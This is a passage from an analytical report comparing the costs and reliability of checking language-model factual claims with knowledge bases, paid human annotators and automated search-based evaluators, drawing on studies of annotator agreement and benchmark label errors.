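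Suppose an evaluator wants to test models on biographies of 183 people, the number in the study by Min and colleagues, and writes about 55 statements on each person. At $2.25 each, these roughly 10,000 statements cost $22,500. If a tenth of them need replacing each year at the same price, three years of upkeep add $6,750, for a total of $29,250. Paying one person to check a claim costs $1 at the pace and wage used for the Curie biography, so the knowledge base becomes cheaper than human checking only after it has been used to check 29,250 claims.

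If the knowledge base can settle half of what the models write, close to the 47% that Garrido-Merchán and Puente could confirm in Wikidata, the evaluator has to submit 58,500 claims to break even. A model that writes 35 facts about each of the 183 people produces about 6,400 claims, so the evaluator would have to test nine models, or about five if the alternative was two annotators per claim. These numbers are illustrative but not absurd, and a laboratory that tests every new version of its model would reach that point. If the evaluator switches to different people, the 10,000 statements are no longer useful and the count starts again.

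This is why evaluators use existing general knowledge bases instead of building their own. At $20 an hour, the 1,875 hours of human checking that KGHaluBench avoided would have cost $37,500. At $2.25 per statement, that would pay for fewer than 17,000 statements, while the test could draw on more than a billion in Wikidata. Wikidata can be that large because it has many uses besides checking language models, which is a minor one, such as supplying links and fact boxes to Wikipedia. Building a knowledge base just for checking makes most sense in a narrow field where the same questions keep coming up, such as a company's own products and prices. The company makes the changes itself, so it knows on the same day which entries are out of date.

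## What does it cost to have people check a response?

The other way to check claims is to pay people to look at the evidence, which costs money for each claim rather than up front. Published prices vary widely. Min and colleagues paid about 12 cents per atomic fact in a biography, while Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 per claim in answers to questions about Japanese rumours. At those prices, checking the four claims about Marie Curie would cost 48 cents or $30. Both prices are plausible, and the cost identity explains most of the gap.

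### Biographies at $4 each

The biography study tested InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which writes its answers from search results. Excluding refusals, the three systems produced about 505 responses containing roughly 17,000 atomic facts. One group of annotators revised the lists of facts. Another group, freelancers on the job site Upwork who listed fact-checking as a skill, then labelled each fact by checking it against the English Wikipedia.

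These freelancers first decided whether a fact was relevant, and didn't look it up if it wasn't. They skipped 10% to 16% of the facts this way, depending on the system. For example, one biography claimed that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. Once the annotator had found no support for that, it no longer mattered whether *Maalaala Mo Kaya* was a television show. The annotators' pay also covered writing corrections for the faulty sentences.

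The freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour, and each response cost $4 to annotate. Responses averaged 26 facts for InstructGPT, 35 for ChatGPT and 41 for PerplexityAI, so each fact cost about 15, 12 and 10 cents respectively. At $20 an hour, $4 pays for 12 minutes of work, or about 21 seconds per fact for ChatGPT. The $4 covers both splitting a response into facts and checking them, and Min and colleagues don't give separate figures, so the checking alone may have taken less time.

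That is far too little time to open a new article for every fact, but one Wikipedia article could be used to check about 100 facts. All the facts in a biography are about the same person, and each job contained all three systems' biographies of that person, because Min and colleagues found that this saved time.

The facts also overlap. One sentence about Garcia's television work produced eight of them, including that she has appeared in various shows, that she has appeared in *ASAP* and that *ASAP* is a show. An annotator can check several of these by looking at her credits once. If the software had split the sentence into four facts, the price per fact would have doubled for almost the same work. A price per fact is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the text was split.

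The other big saving came from using only one annotator for most responses. Min and colleagues assigned two people to 10% of the jobs to measure how often they agreed, so the verdicts on the other 90% each depend on one person's judgment.

### Answers about rumours at $86 each

Niwa and colleagues built their test set, JSFactCheckBench, from harder material. They sampled 85 of the 385 questions in an existing collection based on misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Two models, drawn at random from a pool of eleven, answered each question, giving 170 responses. A small language model split these into 1,952 claims and wrote a search query for each. Software then filtered the top 30 results for each query, leaving an average of 9.4 pages from approved sites per claim.

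The annotators therefore did no searching themselves. Three native speakers working through a professional annotation company each read the question and the full response, then opened the stored pages in order until they could reach a verdict. They recorded the verdict, the page and passage it was based on, and how important the claim was to the question. If a claim was false, they also marked the smallest part that would have to change to make it true.

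The whole job took 294 hours and cost 2.3 million yen, or $14,632. That is $2.50 for each of the 5,856 judgments, $7.50 per claim and about $86 per response. Covering all 385 questions the same way would have cost about $66,000.

These figures probably leave out some of the work. Before the main round, three annotators checked 219 responses in a pilot, more than the final set contains. The pilot showed that the original list of approved sites was too narrow, so Niwa and colleagues added the sites of publicly listed companies and sites that Japanese Wikipedia often cites. The published cost breakdown has no separate entry for the pilot or for the extra annotators who rechecked 50 claims and settled the few cases that the rules for combining labels couldn't resolve.

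The cost of reading also limited the evidence. Niwa and colleagues excluded PDF files because documents of dozens of pages would have made the annotation too expensive. They also told annotators not to use pages that required a login or payment. These restrictions are sensible, but a lot of official statistics and research is published in those forms, so some claims may have stayed undecided because the document that could settle them was too long to pay someone to read.

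### Where the difference comes from

Taking $20 as the middle of the freelancers' pay range, the two studies compare as follows on the terms of the cost identity:

| | Min and colleagues | Niwa and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments per claim | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Time per judgment | 21 seconds | 3 minutes | 8.5 |
| Cost per hour of annotation | $20 | $50 | 2.5 |
| Cost per claim | 12 cents | $7.50 | 63 |

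Time accounts for the largest part of the gap. This would hold at either end of the pay range, where the time ratio is between 6 and 11 and the hourly cost ratio is between 2 and 3.3.

The number of pages is probably the main reason a judgment took so much longer. A biography annotator could keep returning to one article, already knowing where it lists the person's films or awards. In the Japanese study, each stored page appeared as a candidate for fewer than two claims on average, so annotators mostly had new pages to check for each claim. The subject also matters. A date of birth is either in the article or not, whereas a question about nuclear fuel or a gift tax exemption may require reading an official notice carefully.

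The extra labels also took some time, though it is hard to say how much. Copying an address and a passage is quick, and so is deciding whether a claim answers the question. Min and colleagues' annotators had extra work too, because they wrote corrections. The labels probably account for only a small part of the difference.

The $50 an hour is the contract price divided by the recorded hours, not what the annotators earned. A company's price normally covers recruitment, management and profit as well as wages. Researchers who hire freelancers directly do much of that administration themselves, and the $4 doesn't include their time. So the true gap in hourly cost is smaller than the one in the table for a laboratory that would have to pay someone to run the project.

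The easiest way to reduce the cost is to use one annotator per claim instead of three, which would have brought the cost in the Japanese study down to $2.50 per claim. However, the extra annotators also gave that study three chances to find the relevant passage. If one annotator found a passage that supported or refuted a claim and the other two left the claim undecided, the study kept the verdict that had evidence. This is useful when the passage could be on any of ten pages, but it helps much less when the evidence is one short article.

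Checking a response cost $86 for the Japanese responses and $4 for the biographies. This gap is proportionally smaller than the gap per claim because the Japanese responses contained about a third as many claims. A budget based on the number of responses can therefore be far too low if the next model writes longer answers.

### Paying for claims that stay undecided

The $7.50 is the price of examining a claim, whether or not the annotators reached a verdict. They settled 1,179 of the 1,913 claims in the final set as supported or refuted. Another 559 stayed undecided, and 175 were uncheckable statements, such as opinions or the model's remarks about its own abilities. Dividing the total bill by the number of settled claims gives $12.41 each.

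The undecided claims probably cost more than average to check. An annotator could stop reading as soon as a page settled the claim, but had to go through all the pages before giving up. Some true claims also required going through every page. One claim stated that Japan's weather agency had not announced that extreme heat would begin in April 2024. Nobody publishes a page to say that no such announcement exists, so the annotators had to look through every candidate page and could accept the claim only if none mentioned one.

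The annotators used 667 of the 10,011 stored pages as evidence, or 6.7%. They didn't always read every page, because they stopped early when they could, and they recorded only one page per judgment even if others would also have worked. Still, most of what the search returned was no help. Annotators used 8.5% of the pages from national government sites but only 2.7% of those from the additional sites of listed companies. Putting the more promising pages first might have saved some reading, although it wouldn't have helped with claims that had no evidence in the set.

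### What happens when the evidence is supplied

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, paid even less than Min and colleagues for a task that sounds harder. They studied biographies that mix up people with the same name. For example, one model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports each fact separately, but the man born in 1936 was a swimmer and the one who died in 1970 was known for American football. Their score, D-FActScore, counts a fact as supported only if it is true of the person the paragraph appears to describe.

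Three freelancers with fact-checking experience annotated 300 of these paragraphs. For each one, they decided how many people it seemed to be about, matched each person to a Wikipedia page and checked the facts against that page. Each paragraph took 3 to 5 minutes and paid $2, or $24 to $40 an hour. The paragraphs averaged 21 facts, so each fact cost just under 10 cents and took 9 to 14 seconds. A second person also annotated a tenth of the paragraphs, which brought the total cost to about $660.

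Two features of the study kept the price down. Chiang and Lee gave the annotators the Wikipedia pages of everyone with the name in question, so the annotators didn't have to find the pages themselves. The models had also written the paragraphs from Wikipedia passages, and annotators found support for 92% to 98% of the facts somewhere in Wikipedia. Finding a sentence that confirms a fact is much faster than reading a whole page to make sure that nothing does, so a less accurate model would probably have cost more to check.

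Workers who check faithfulness are also given the evidence. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, spent just over $750 to have crowd workers assess 420 summaries, or about $1.80 per summary. For each summary, three workers judged whether each sentence agreed with the source text, and three did a separate task on whether the summary covered the main points, at about 30 cents per worker. The price per summary isn't directly comparable with the price of checking a biography, because the workers judged whole sentences and only half of the work concerned factuality.

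A complete human evaluation of the six models on the 1,400-document test set would have covered 8,400 summaries and cost about $15,000. This was too expensive, so people assessed 5% of the summaries and software assessed the full set.

The same paper reports that an earlier collection, UniSumEval, cost over $30,000 for 2,025 summaries. That is nearly $15 each, eight times as much as in the later study, although the two used similar annotation tasks. The later study may have cost less because it reused lists of main points that people had already verified for UniSumEval. If so, its $750 price depends partly on work that someone else had paid for.

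### Fact-checkers, doctors and lawyers

The prices so far are for people who compare a claim with a limited set of pages. A professional fact-checker at a news organisation may check a claim from a politician's speech, may need to make phone calls or request documents to find evidence, and usually produces a published article that has to stand up to complaints. None of these annotation studies timed that kind of work, so their figures of three minutes or 21 seconds shouldn't be applied to it.

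If settling the claim about the vote in the Curie biography took an hour at $20 an hour, it would cost as much as checking 167 facts at the price in the biography study. Annotators in a large project would probably have marked the claim as undecided and moved on.

Researchers can sometimes use professional fact-checks without paying for them. Niwa and colleagues note that several earlier datasets took their claims from published fact-checking articles, so each claim already came with a verdict and evidence. Statements in a model's answer come with neither, so someone has to check each one from scratch. Niwa and colleagues give this as a reason why such test sets are small, and mention one with 678 claims and another with 532 text segments.

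Expert knowledge raises the hourly rate much further. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) say in *Metric Match* that labelling by an oncologist can cost up to $500 an hour and that some tasks take several hours. They give the figure as background and cite another work for it. It is also a maximum, so it shouldn't be read as the normal price of a doctor's time, let alone a lawyer's or a scientist's.

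The $500 hourly rate is still useful as an upper limit. At that rate, a three-minute judgment costs $25, and the 294 hours in the Japanese study would have cost $147,000 instead of $14,632. Using experts only for the medical and health questions would still have been expensive. These made up 24 of the 85 questions, and if they had an average number of claims, paying one oncologist to judge each claim once would have cost about $13,800, nearly as much as the entire study. For professions with other rates, each $100 difference in the hourly rate changes the cost of a three-minute judgment by $5.

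Many medical claims can be checked without a doctor. Niwa and colleagues could use general annotators even for questions such as whether drinking baking soda cures cancer, because they had limited the evidence to accountable sources. The annotators used the Japanese health ministry's site most often. If a ministry page answers the question directly, a careful reader can compare it with the claim. An expert is needed when someone has to interpret the evidence before comparing it with the claim, as with a clinical record or a set of trials with conflicting results.

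### Thirteen sets of 500 biographies

After the human study, Min and colleagues compared biographies of 500 more people, written by 12 models and by humans. They scored these automatically because having people check all 6,500 biographies (13 × 500) at $4 each would have cost $26,000. In the paper's conclusion, they put the saving at $65,000, but that implies $10 per biography, which contradicts the $4 they report elsewhere, so $26,000 is the better figure.

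It is a slight overestimate, because some models refused some of the requests and not every person had a human-written biography. About 5,920 texts remained, which would cost $23,700. They contained roughly 196,000 atomic facts. The same volume at the prices in the Japanese study would cost far more:

| Pricing | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Biography study, per response | 5,920 × $4 | $23,700 |
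| Japanese study, per response | 5,920 × $86 | $510,000 |
| Japanese study, per claim with one annotator | 196,000 × $2.50 | $490,000 |
| Japanese study, per claim with three annotators | 196,000 × $7.50 | $1.47 million |

The price per claim is a better basis for the estimate than the price per response, since these biographies averaged 33 facts and the Japanese responses only about 11 claims. With three annotators, the work would take about 29,500 hours, or nearly 15 years for one full-time person. This estimate is too high for checking biographies against Wikipedia, where one article covers many facts, but it is a reasonable guess for comparing 13 systems on the same number of claims when the questions require the open web.

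The cost of checking also varies widely between models, which the totals don't show. GPT-4 wrote about 61 facts per biography, and Alpaca 13B, a small open model, wrote about 17. At 12 cents per fact, GPT-4's answers to the 500 prompts would cost $3,200 to check and Alpaca's would cost $1,000. A flat price of $4 per response is therefore too low for the models that write the most.

The comparison with a purpose-built knowledge base assumed that a human check costs $1 per claim, so these prices change the result. The example knowledge base costs $29,250 in total. If a human check costs 12 cents, the knowledge base would have to settle about 244,000 claims before it was cheaper than people, but at $7.50 per check it would need only 3,900. It is hard to find a cheaper option than paying people when the evidence is one familiar article, but the cost rises quickly when they have to read many different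 pages.

### Paying again for every new model

People have to write the answer key for a multiple-choice test only once, because the same key works for every model. Free text has no such key, and a new version of a model writes new sentences with new mistakes. People therefore have to check its responses again, except for claims they have already checked.

The Japanese data suggest that few claims recur. Two models answered every question, yet Niwa and colleagues found only 19 duplicates among 1,952 claims. Counting claims that say the same thing in different words would certainly raise that number, and claims probably recur more in biographies, since most texts about a person include the same birthplace and profession. But a person or a program would first have to recognise that two claims are equivalent. The claims that recur most reliably are also likely to be well-known facts, which were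 already cheap to check.

Evaluators would therefore have to pay most of the cost again for each release. Ten of the models that Min and colleagues scored had come out within two months. At $4 per response, checking 500 biographies from each would have cost $20,000 in total. The biographies contained about 15,400 facts per model on average, so paying three annotators a combined $7.50 per claim would have cost about $115,000 per model. A developer comparing several versions during training would face the same bill for each, and would have to wait for the results before deciding which version to keep.

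Existing labels also go out of date. Niwa and colleagues expect to have to update both their verdicts and the evidence behind them. The answers to 21 of their 85 questions could change within a year, for instance because they depend on a company's current products. Rechecking only the claims from those questions would cost about $3,600 a year, a quarter of the original cost. That would keep the verdicts on the 170 old responses correct, but it wouldn't provide verdicts on a new model's answers.

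## How often are the human labels right?

Researchers use human verdicts to score language models directly and as gold labels, the verdicts treated as correct when testing fact-checking software. There is seldom an answer key for these verdicts, so most studies report how often independent annotators agreed with each other. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) instead hid claims with known answers among the real ones. Specialists labelled only 61% of the hidden claims correctly at first, although the test was unusual.

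### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement, the share of claims on which annotators give the same verdict, is easy to understand, but some of it comes from chance. If 95% of a model's claims are true, two annotators who guess "supported" at random 95% of the time, without reading anything, will still agree on about 90% of them.

Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over the claims. Pₑ is the share that would agree if every verdict came at random from the overall mix of labels. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

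Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, report both raw agreement and kappa for the same data. Three students with access to the whole web judged whether 786 facts from model-written biographies were supported. All three agreed on 685 of them, or 87%. On each of the other 101, two students agreed and one did not, so one pair in three matched:

P = (685 + 101 × 1/3) / 786 = 0.9143

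The published kappa is 0.7655, which implies that about 76% of the labels were of one kind, presumably "supported". That gives:

Pₑ = 0.76² + 0.24² = 0.6352

κ = (0.9143 − 0.6352) / (1 − 0.6352) = 0.765

The same labels therefore show 87% agreement if all three students have to match, 91% agreement across pairs of students, and a kappa of 0.77 after correcting for chance. Kappa also depends heavily on the mix of labels. If 95% of the labels had been "supported", the same 91% pairwise agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.10.

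Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is almost identical to kappa when there are two labels and every claim has the same number of annotators. For the students, it is also 0.77. Alpha is more flexible because it still works when some claims have two annotators and others have three. On a graded scale, it can also count a small difference between labels as a smaller disagreement than a large one.

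### Does agreement fall when annotators search more widely?

The lowest published figure comes from Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, who had specialists with fact-checking experience judge claims from AI answers about political news. The studies below run from the narrowest search to the widest:

| Study | Annotators and claims | Evidence | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
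| Niwa and colleagues | Two relabellers compared with the original label, 50 claims | The passage behind the original label | 94%, all three labels |
| Min and colleagues | Two freelancers, on 10% of the jobs | English Wikipedia | 96%, 90% and 88% for the three systems |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three students, 786 facts | Open web | 87%, all three; kappa 0.77 |
| Wilde and colleagues | At least two specialists, about 300 claims | Open web | Alpha 0.39 |

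Agreement seems to fall as the search widens, but the last column mixes different measures. About a fifth of the NewsBench test claims were unsupported, so an alpha of 0.39 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 80%. The biography study's agreement rates and label shares imply a kappa of roughly 0.93 for InstructGPT, 0.82 for ChatGPT and 0.73 for PerplexityAI, assuming the rates cover all three labels, including "irrelevant". If they cover only supported and unsupported facts, PerplexityAI's kappa would be nearer 0.5.

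On these estimates, students who could search the whole web agreed about as well on biographies as freelancers who used only Wikipedia. Agreement was much lower on political news than on biographies, even though annotators could search the whole web for both. Within the Wikipedia study, the disagreement rate tripled from 4% for InstructGPT to 12% for PerplexityAI, although the source and the pool of annotators were the same. The subject and wording of the claims therefore seem to matter more than the breadth of the search. A proper test would give the same people the same claims with narrow and wide evidence, and none of these studies did that.

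The 94% figure measures how often people who read the same passage reach the same verdict, not whether they would have found the passage. It also comes from only 50 claims, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%.

The NewsBench alpha of 0.39 for agreement about facts is low even by the standards of that benchmark. The alpha was 0.83 for classifying a source by type, 0.72 for judging whether an answer was politically neutral and 0.65 for the direction of its political lean. Oddly, specialists agreed less about facts than about neutrality, possibly because they had a detailed flowchart for neutrality. Revised guidelines helped elsewhere in the benchmark, raising the alpha for source types from 0.74 to 0.82. An earlier set of about 200 claims also gave a low alpha for facts, 0.47, so the 0.39 is not a fluke of one sample.

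### What annotators disagree about

Many disagreements are about how strictly to read a claim. Of the disagreements Min and colleagues sorted, 21% came from different interpretations of a fact, 21% from subjective wording, 16% from facts that Wikipedia implies without stating and 11% from how strict the annotator was. For example, one model called the actor Chadwick Boseman a producer, which he isn't known as, though he did produce a music video. Another claim said a building was the first in Edmonton with LEED environmental certification, while Wikipedia says it was the first city project to achieve LEED Gold.

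Plain mistakes made up another 21%. One annotator missed that the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed, which is listed in a table on the England team's page. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 of their split verdicts and attributed 24% to mistakes. The rest included disagreements over whether *City of Men*, which is also the title of a film, is a television series, and whether Ramesses III "established the stability" of Egypt by defending it from invaders.

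These shares imply that plain mistakes caused disagreement on about 2% of the facts in the biography study and 3% in the students' data. The true error rates are at least this high, since a mistake shows up this way only if another annotator gives a different verdict.

Wilde and colleagues recorded their specialists' reasoning and traced most of the disagreement to how strictly each specialist applied the standard. For example, one claim was that most states openly criticise the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure. The specialists could agree on what various governments had said and still disagree on whether that amounted to "most states".

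With a third annotator, a majority vote can correct an oversight, such as one annotator missing a table. Voting helps less with an ambiguous phrase like "most states", because it only shows which reading was more common among the annotators hired. For NewsBench, a more senior expert settled these cases, which at least makes the standard more consistent.

Different instructions can also lead annotators to label the same claim differently. The NewsBench specialists could mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and had to mark everything else true. The biography annotators had to mark a fact as unsupported if Wikipedia didn't mention it. A claim with no evidence either way would therefore be marked true in the first study and unsupported in the second, even if the annotators in each study agreed perfectly with one another.

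### Why agreement doesn't prove correctness

Annotators who read the same misleading source can agree on the wrong answer. If two people checked the claim that Curie lost by one vote against only the page that gives the vote as 28 to 27, both would mark it as supported, and raw agreement would be 100%.

Annotators can also judge every fact correctly and still approve a false text. This happens with biographies that mix up different people, which Chiang and Lee studied. One text about "John Hemming" combines three men of that name. It scores 100% if annotators check each fact separately, but 71% if all the facts must be true of the same person. This requirement lowered the human scores by 8 to 16 points across the biographies by two of the models Chiang and Lee tested.

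Annotators don't always judge independently. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, second annotators who were slightly outside their field often deferred to the first annotator. Huang and colleagues concluded that this could raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

### Specialists tested on known answers

For their main experiment, Huang and colleagues used deep research reports, long documents that a model writes after searching the web for sources. They recruited PhD students who had published in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health or engineering management. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty, received a report on each, and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, so there were apparently only five students. The students labelled 621 sentences, selected to favour those that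 were important or likely to be wrong.

The researchers hid 143 test claims among these. They made 120 of them by adding an error to a real sentence. In one, they swapped the findings of two cited papers. In another, they changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a third, they changed persistence from one of several factors in learners' listening scores to the main factor. The remaining 23 claims were true, narrow in scope and backed by a citation.

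The students labelled 87 of the 143 claims correctly, or 60.8%, despite reporting high confidence. Marking every test claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. Only 23 of the claims were true, so most of the students' 56 wrong labels were errors they missed. They caught between 64 of the 120 errors (53%), if they labelled every true claim correctly, and 87 (73%), if they labelled every true claim incorrectly. The actual rate is probably near the bottom of that range, since people who miss this many errors are likely to accept most true claims too.

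Their accuracy on ordinary claims was probably higher. Of the sentences the researchers had not altered, 27% were unsupported according to the final labels. An annotator who accepted every true claim and caught 53% of the errors would label 87% of these sentences correctly. This estimate is generous, because few annotators accept every true claim, and real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. Still, 60.8% is not a good estimate of an expert's typical accuracy. It is more worrying that one careful reader may miss close to half of the errors.

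The sample has only 143 claims, so the margin of error is about eight points either way, and it is wider in practice because the claims come from so few people and reports. Low effort is unlikely to explain the score, since the pay averaged about $30 an hour and the students knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive all of it. Faulty test claims are also unlikely to explain it. About a month later, the researchers showed the students how they had made the claims, and the students confirmed 99.3% of the answers.

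Lack of time is a more plausible cause. The whole project took over 400 hours, and the first round accounted for about 65% of the experts' time. In that round, they spent roughly 17 minutes per sentence if the hours covered all 944 sentences in the full dataset, or 25 minutes if they covered only the 621 test sentences. Both figures are well above the three minutes in the Japanese study, but in the pilot a hard claim could take hours and attention declined over long sessions, so more time per claim might have raised the score.

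### Judging disputes raised by software

The students then did three more rounds. In each round, a program checked the same sentences. Where its result differed from the current label, the student compared the program's evidence with the existing reasoning and decided whether to change the label. The program was stronger each time, and the students didn't know how reliable it was. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9%.

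The final score means the students labeled 130 of the 143 claims correctly. Whatever labels they gave the true claims, they must have caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors, compared with at most 87 in the first round, so they did get better at detecting errors. But after the first round of disputes, they would still have scored higher by marking every claim as unsupported, and only the last round put them clearly ahead of that approach.

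The results of the first round of disputes, converted from percentages to claims, show how the students used the software's evidence:

| Student's first label | Software's verdict | Ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |

When only one side was right, the students ended up with the correct label in 51 of 63 cases. They kept 19 of the 23 correct labels that the software contradicted, so they didn't simply defer to it.

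Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same claims again. The students became more familiar with the reports, and the number of sentences that needed their attention fell from 621 to 361, then 247 and 182. The third row of the table doesn't rule this out. The students corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the software had wrong, but they reviewed only disputed labels, so they usually had no reason to reopen those claims. To measure the effect of a second look, the researchers would have needed a round in which the students rechecked their labels without the software's evidence, but there was no such round. The new evidence probably accounts for most of the improvement, but the size of its contribution is unknown.

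Even the audited labels were not completely stable. When the students relabelled the ordinary sentences about a month later, while able to see all the software's verdicts, 92.7% of their new labels matched their earlier ones.

### Wrong labels in published test sets

Huang and colleagues also looked for wrong labels in three older test sets by rechecking cases where their software disagreed with the original label. The most informative audit is of SciFact, which takes claims from scientific papers and stores the sentences from an abstract that justify each verdict. The software disagreed with 29 of the 188 labels tested. In 12 of these cases, the stored sentences didn't justify the label. For the other 17, experts compared the two explanations without knowing which was which. They sided with the software in four cases and with the original label in six, and couldn't decide in seven.

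In total, at least 16 labels (8.5%) were wrong or lacked proper evidence. One was a "true" label on the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reported no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it also described a rare mutation that was more frequent in patients. If all 16 labels are wrong, a perfect evaluator would score 91.5% against the original set.

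The correction raised the software's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. The second figure assumes that the experts would have sided with the software equally often in the cases they couldn't decide. Without that assumption, it is 93.1%. The audit needed little labour because people re-examined only 29 of the 188 claims. But nobody rechecked the 159 labels that matched the software's, so any errors common to both remain. The researchers were also auditing labels that counted against their own software, although the blind comparison reduces that concern.

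Some of the disputes arise because the labels and the software measure different things. A SciFact label records whether a given abstract supports the claim (faithfulness), while the software searched the wider literature to check whether the claim was true. For example, one label accepted the claim that ADHD drugs don't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events. Newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease, but the label may still have been right for its abstract.

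The evidence from the other two test sets is weaker, because neither includes the reasons for its labels. In a sample of 200 claims from Factcheck-Bench, the researchers attributed 32 of 36 disagreements to problems with the labels. In one case, an annotator had rejected the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy. In ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, blind reviewers sided with the software in 28 of 30 disputed cases. The reviewers could use language models, so they may have made some of the same mistakes as the software.

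The NewsBench labels had similar problems. A senior fact-checker reviewed over 200 claims that the specialists had marked as true and the software as false. In 60% of them, the software was right or the claim had a real flaw. For example, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Because the review covered disputed claims, the 60% figure is a poor guide to the accuracy of the other labels.

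Min and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 30 PerplexityAI facts that annotators had marked as unsupported and found three wrong labels, usually because the information was not on the person's own page. With so small a sample, the true error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Unsupported facts made up about 12% of PerplexityAI's output, so correcting a tenth of those labels would raise its factual precision by about one percentage point. That wouldn't change the order of the three systems, which scored 42%, 58% and 71%, but it could decide a comparison between two models a point apart.

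## How does automated evidence gathering work, and what does it cost?

An automated evaluator gathers evidence for each claim and gives a verdict without human help. In published tests that searched the web, most systems cost between 0.06 and 1.7 cents per claim, compared with 12 cents in the biography study. The price depends heavily on which language model judges the claims. With one of the strongest models of 2024, it rose to 23 cents per claim, more than the freelancers cost.

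### The Curie biography, step by step

The first step is to extract claims from the text. VeriScore, the program by Song and colleagues, sends a language model one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after, so the model can tell who a word like "her" refers to. VeriScore keeps an event's date and place in the same claim, so "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" would probably stay one claim instead of two, which halves the work of checking it.

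SAFE extracts the facts first and then restores the missing context, with a separate model call for each fact. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people examine 451 facts that SAFE had extracted, and 12.7% were still incomplete, about half of them because a condition was missing. For example, one response said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, and SAFE kept only the fall in price. A checker would then be judging a claim that the response never made. Liu and colleagues' own program uses three models to look for such gaps and further calls to repair them, which makes the claims more complete but costs more.

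The next steps are writing a query and searching. VeriScore sends the claim itself as the query to Serper, a service that gives programs access to Google's results, and gets back up to ten titles, links and snippets (the line or two of text under each link). SAFE has a model write a query, adds the results to its evidence, and repeats this five times by default.

The model then judges the claim, usually from the snippets alone. This is quick but risky, because a snippet can omit relevant facts. For the claim about the Academy's vote, the top snippet might give the count as 28 to 27 without showing that there were two ballots. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar mistake that SAFE made when checking the claim that the film *City of God* was nominated for four Academy Awards. SAFE's searches kept returning the same snippet, which listed "75 wins & 50 nominations" from all awards, and SAFE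 wrongly concluded that the film had 50 Academy Award nominations.

Finally, the program combines the verdicts into a score. Factual precision does not measure coverage, so VeriScore combines it with recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. K is the median number of claims in responses to that type of prompt.

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

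If the Curie biography has four claims, three of them supported, and K is 6, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.50 and its score is 0.60. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a slightly different score, in which recall counts every claim, not just the supported ones. This raises the biography's score to 0.71 with the same verdicts.

### Where the calls multiply

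Rajendhran and colleagues counted the requests VeriScore makes for an average response of 14 sentences and 23 claims. It makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more model calls for the verdicts. These 60 requests take about 100 seconds.

SAFE makes far more calls. According to Zhao and colleagues, each fact needs one call to restore its context, one to check its relevance, five to write queries and one to give the verdict, plus five searches. Song and colleagues estimated that the fixed instructions for the first two calls cost about $1.70 per 100 claims with GPT-4 in 2024, excluding the text of the claims themselves.

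The table shows roughly how many requests each design needs for a response with 30 claims. At VeriScore's ratio of claims to sentences, such a response has about 18 sentences.

| Design | Model calls after extraction | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 240 | 150 |
| BAFE, if Wikipedia supports two thirds of the claims | 60 | 10 |
| FIRE with a small model | 40 | 10 |
| VeriScore | 30 | 30 |
| VeriFastScore | 1, including extraction | 18 |

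### The bill for 30 claims

The running cost of a check is:

cost = claims × (searches × price per search + tokens × price per token)

Searches and tokens are both counted per claim. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token.

Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) paid about a tenth of a cent per search in *FIRE*. In *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) spent about $50 on 13,000 requests to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which used 17 million tokens. That works out at about 1,300 tokens per request and $3 per million tokens. They call these completion tokens, meaning text that the models wrote, but the answers they were checking averaged only about 25 tokens, so the count presumably includes the instructions and evidence that the models read.

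With one search and one verdict per claim, 30 claims cost:

30 × (1 × $0.001 + 1,300 × $0.000003) = 30 × $0.0049 = $0.147

Extraction isn't in the formula because it depends on the number of sentences. Eighteen more calls would add 7 cents, for a total of about 22 cents.

SAFE's eight calls and five searches per claim would cost much more:

30 × (5 × $0.001 + 8 × 1,300 × $0.000003) = 30 × $0.0362 = $1.09

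This estimate is probably too high, because a call that only writes a query needs fewer tokens than one that gives a verdict. But it shows that the number of calls affects the cost more than the number of claims, which is the same in both cases.

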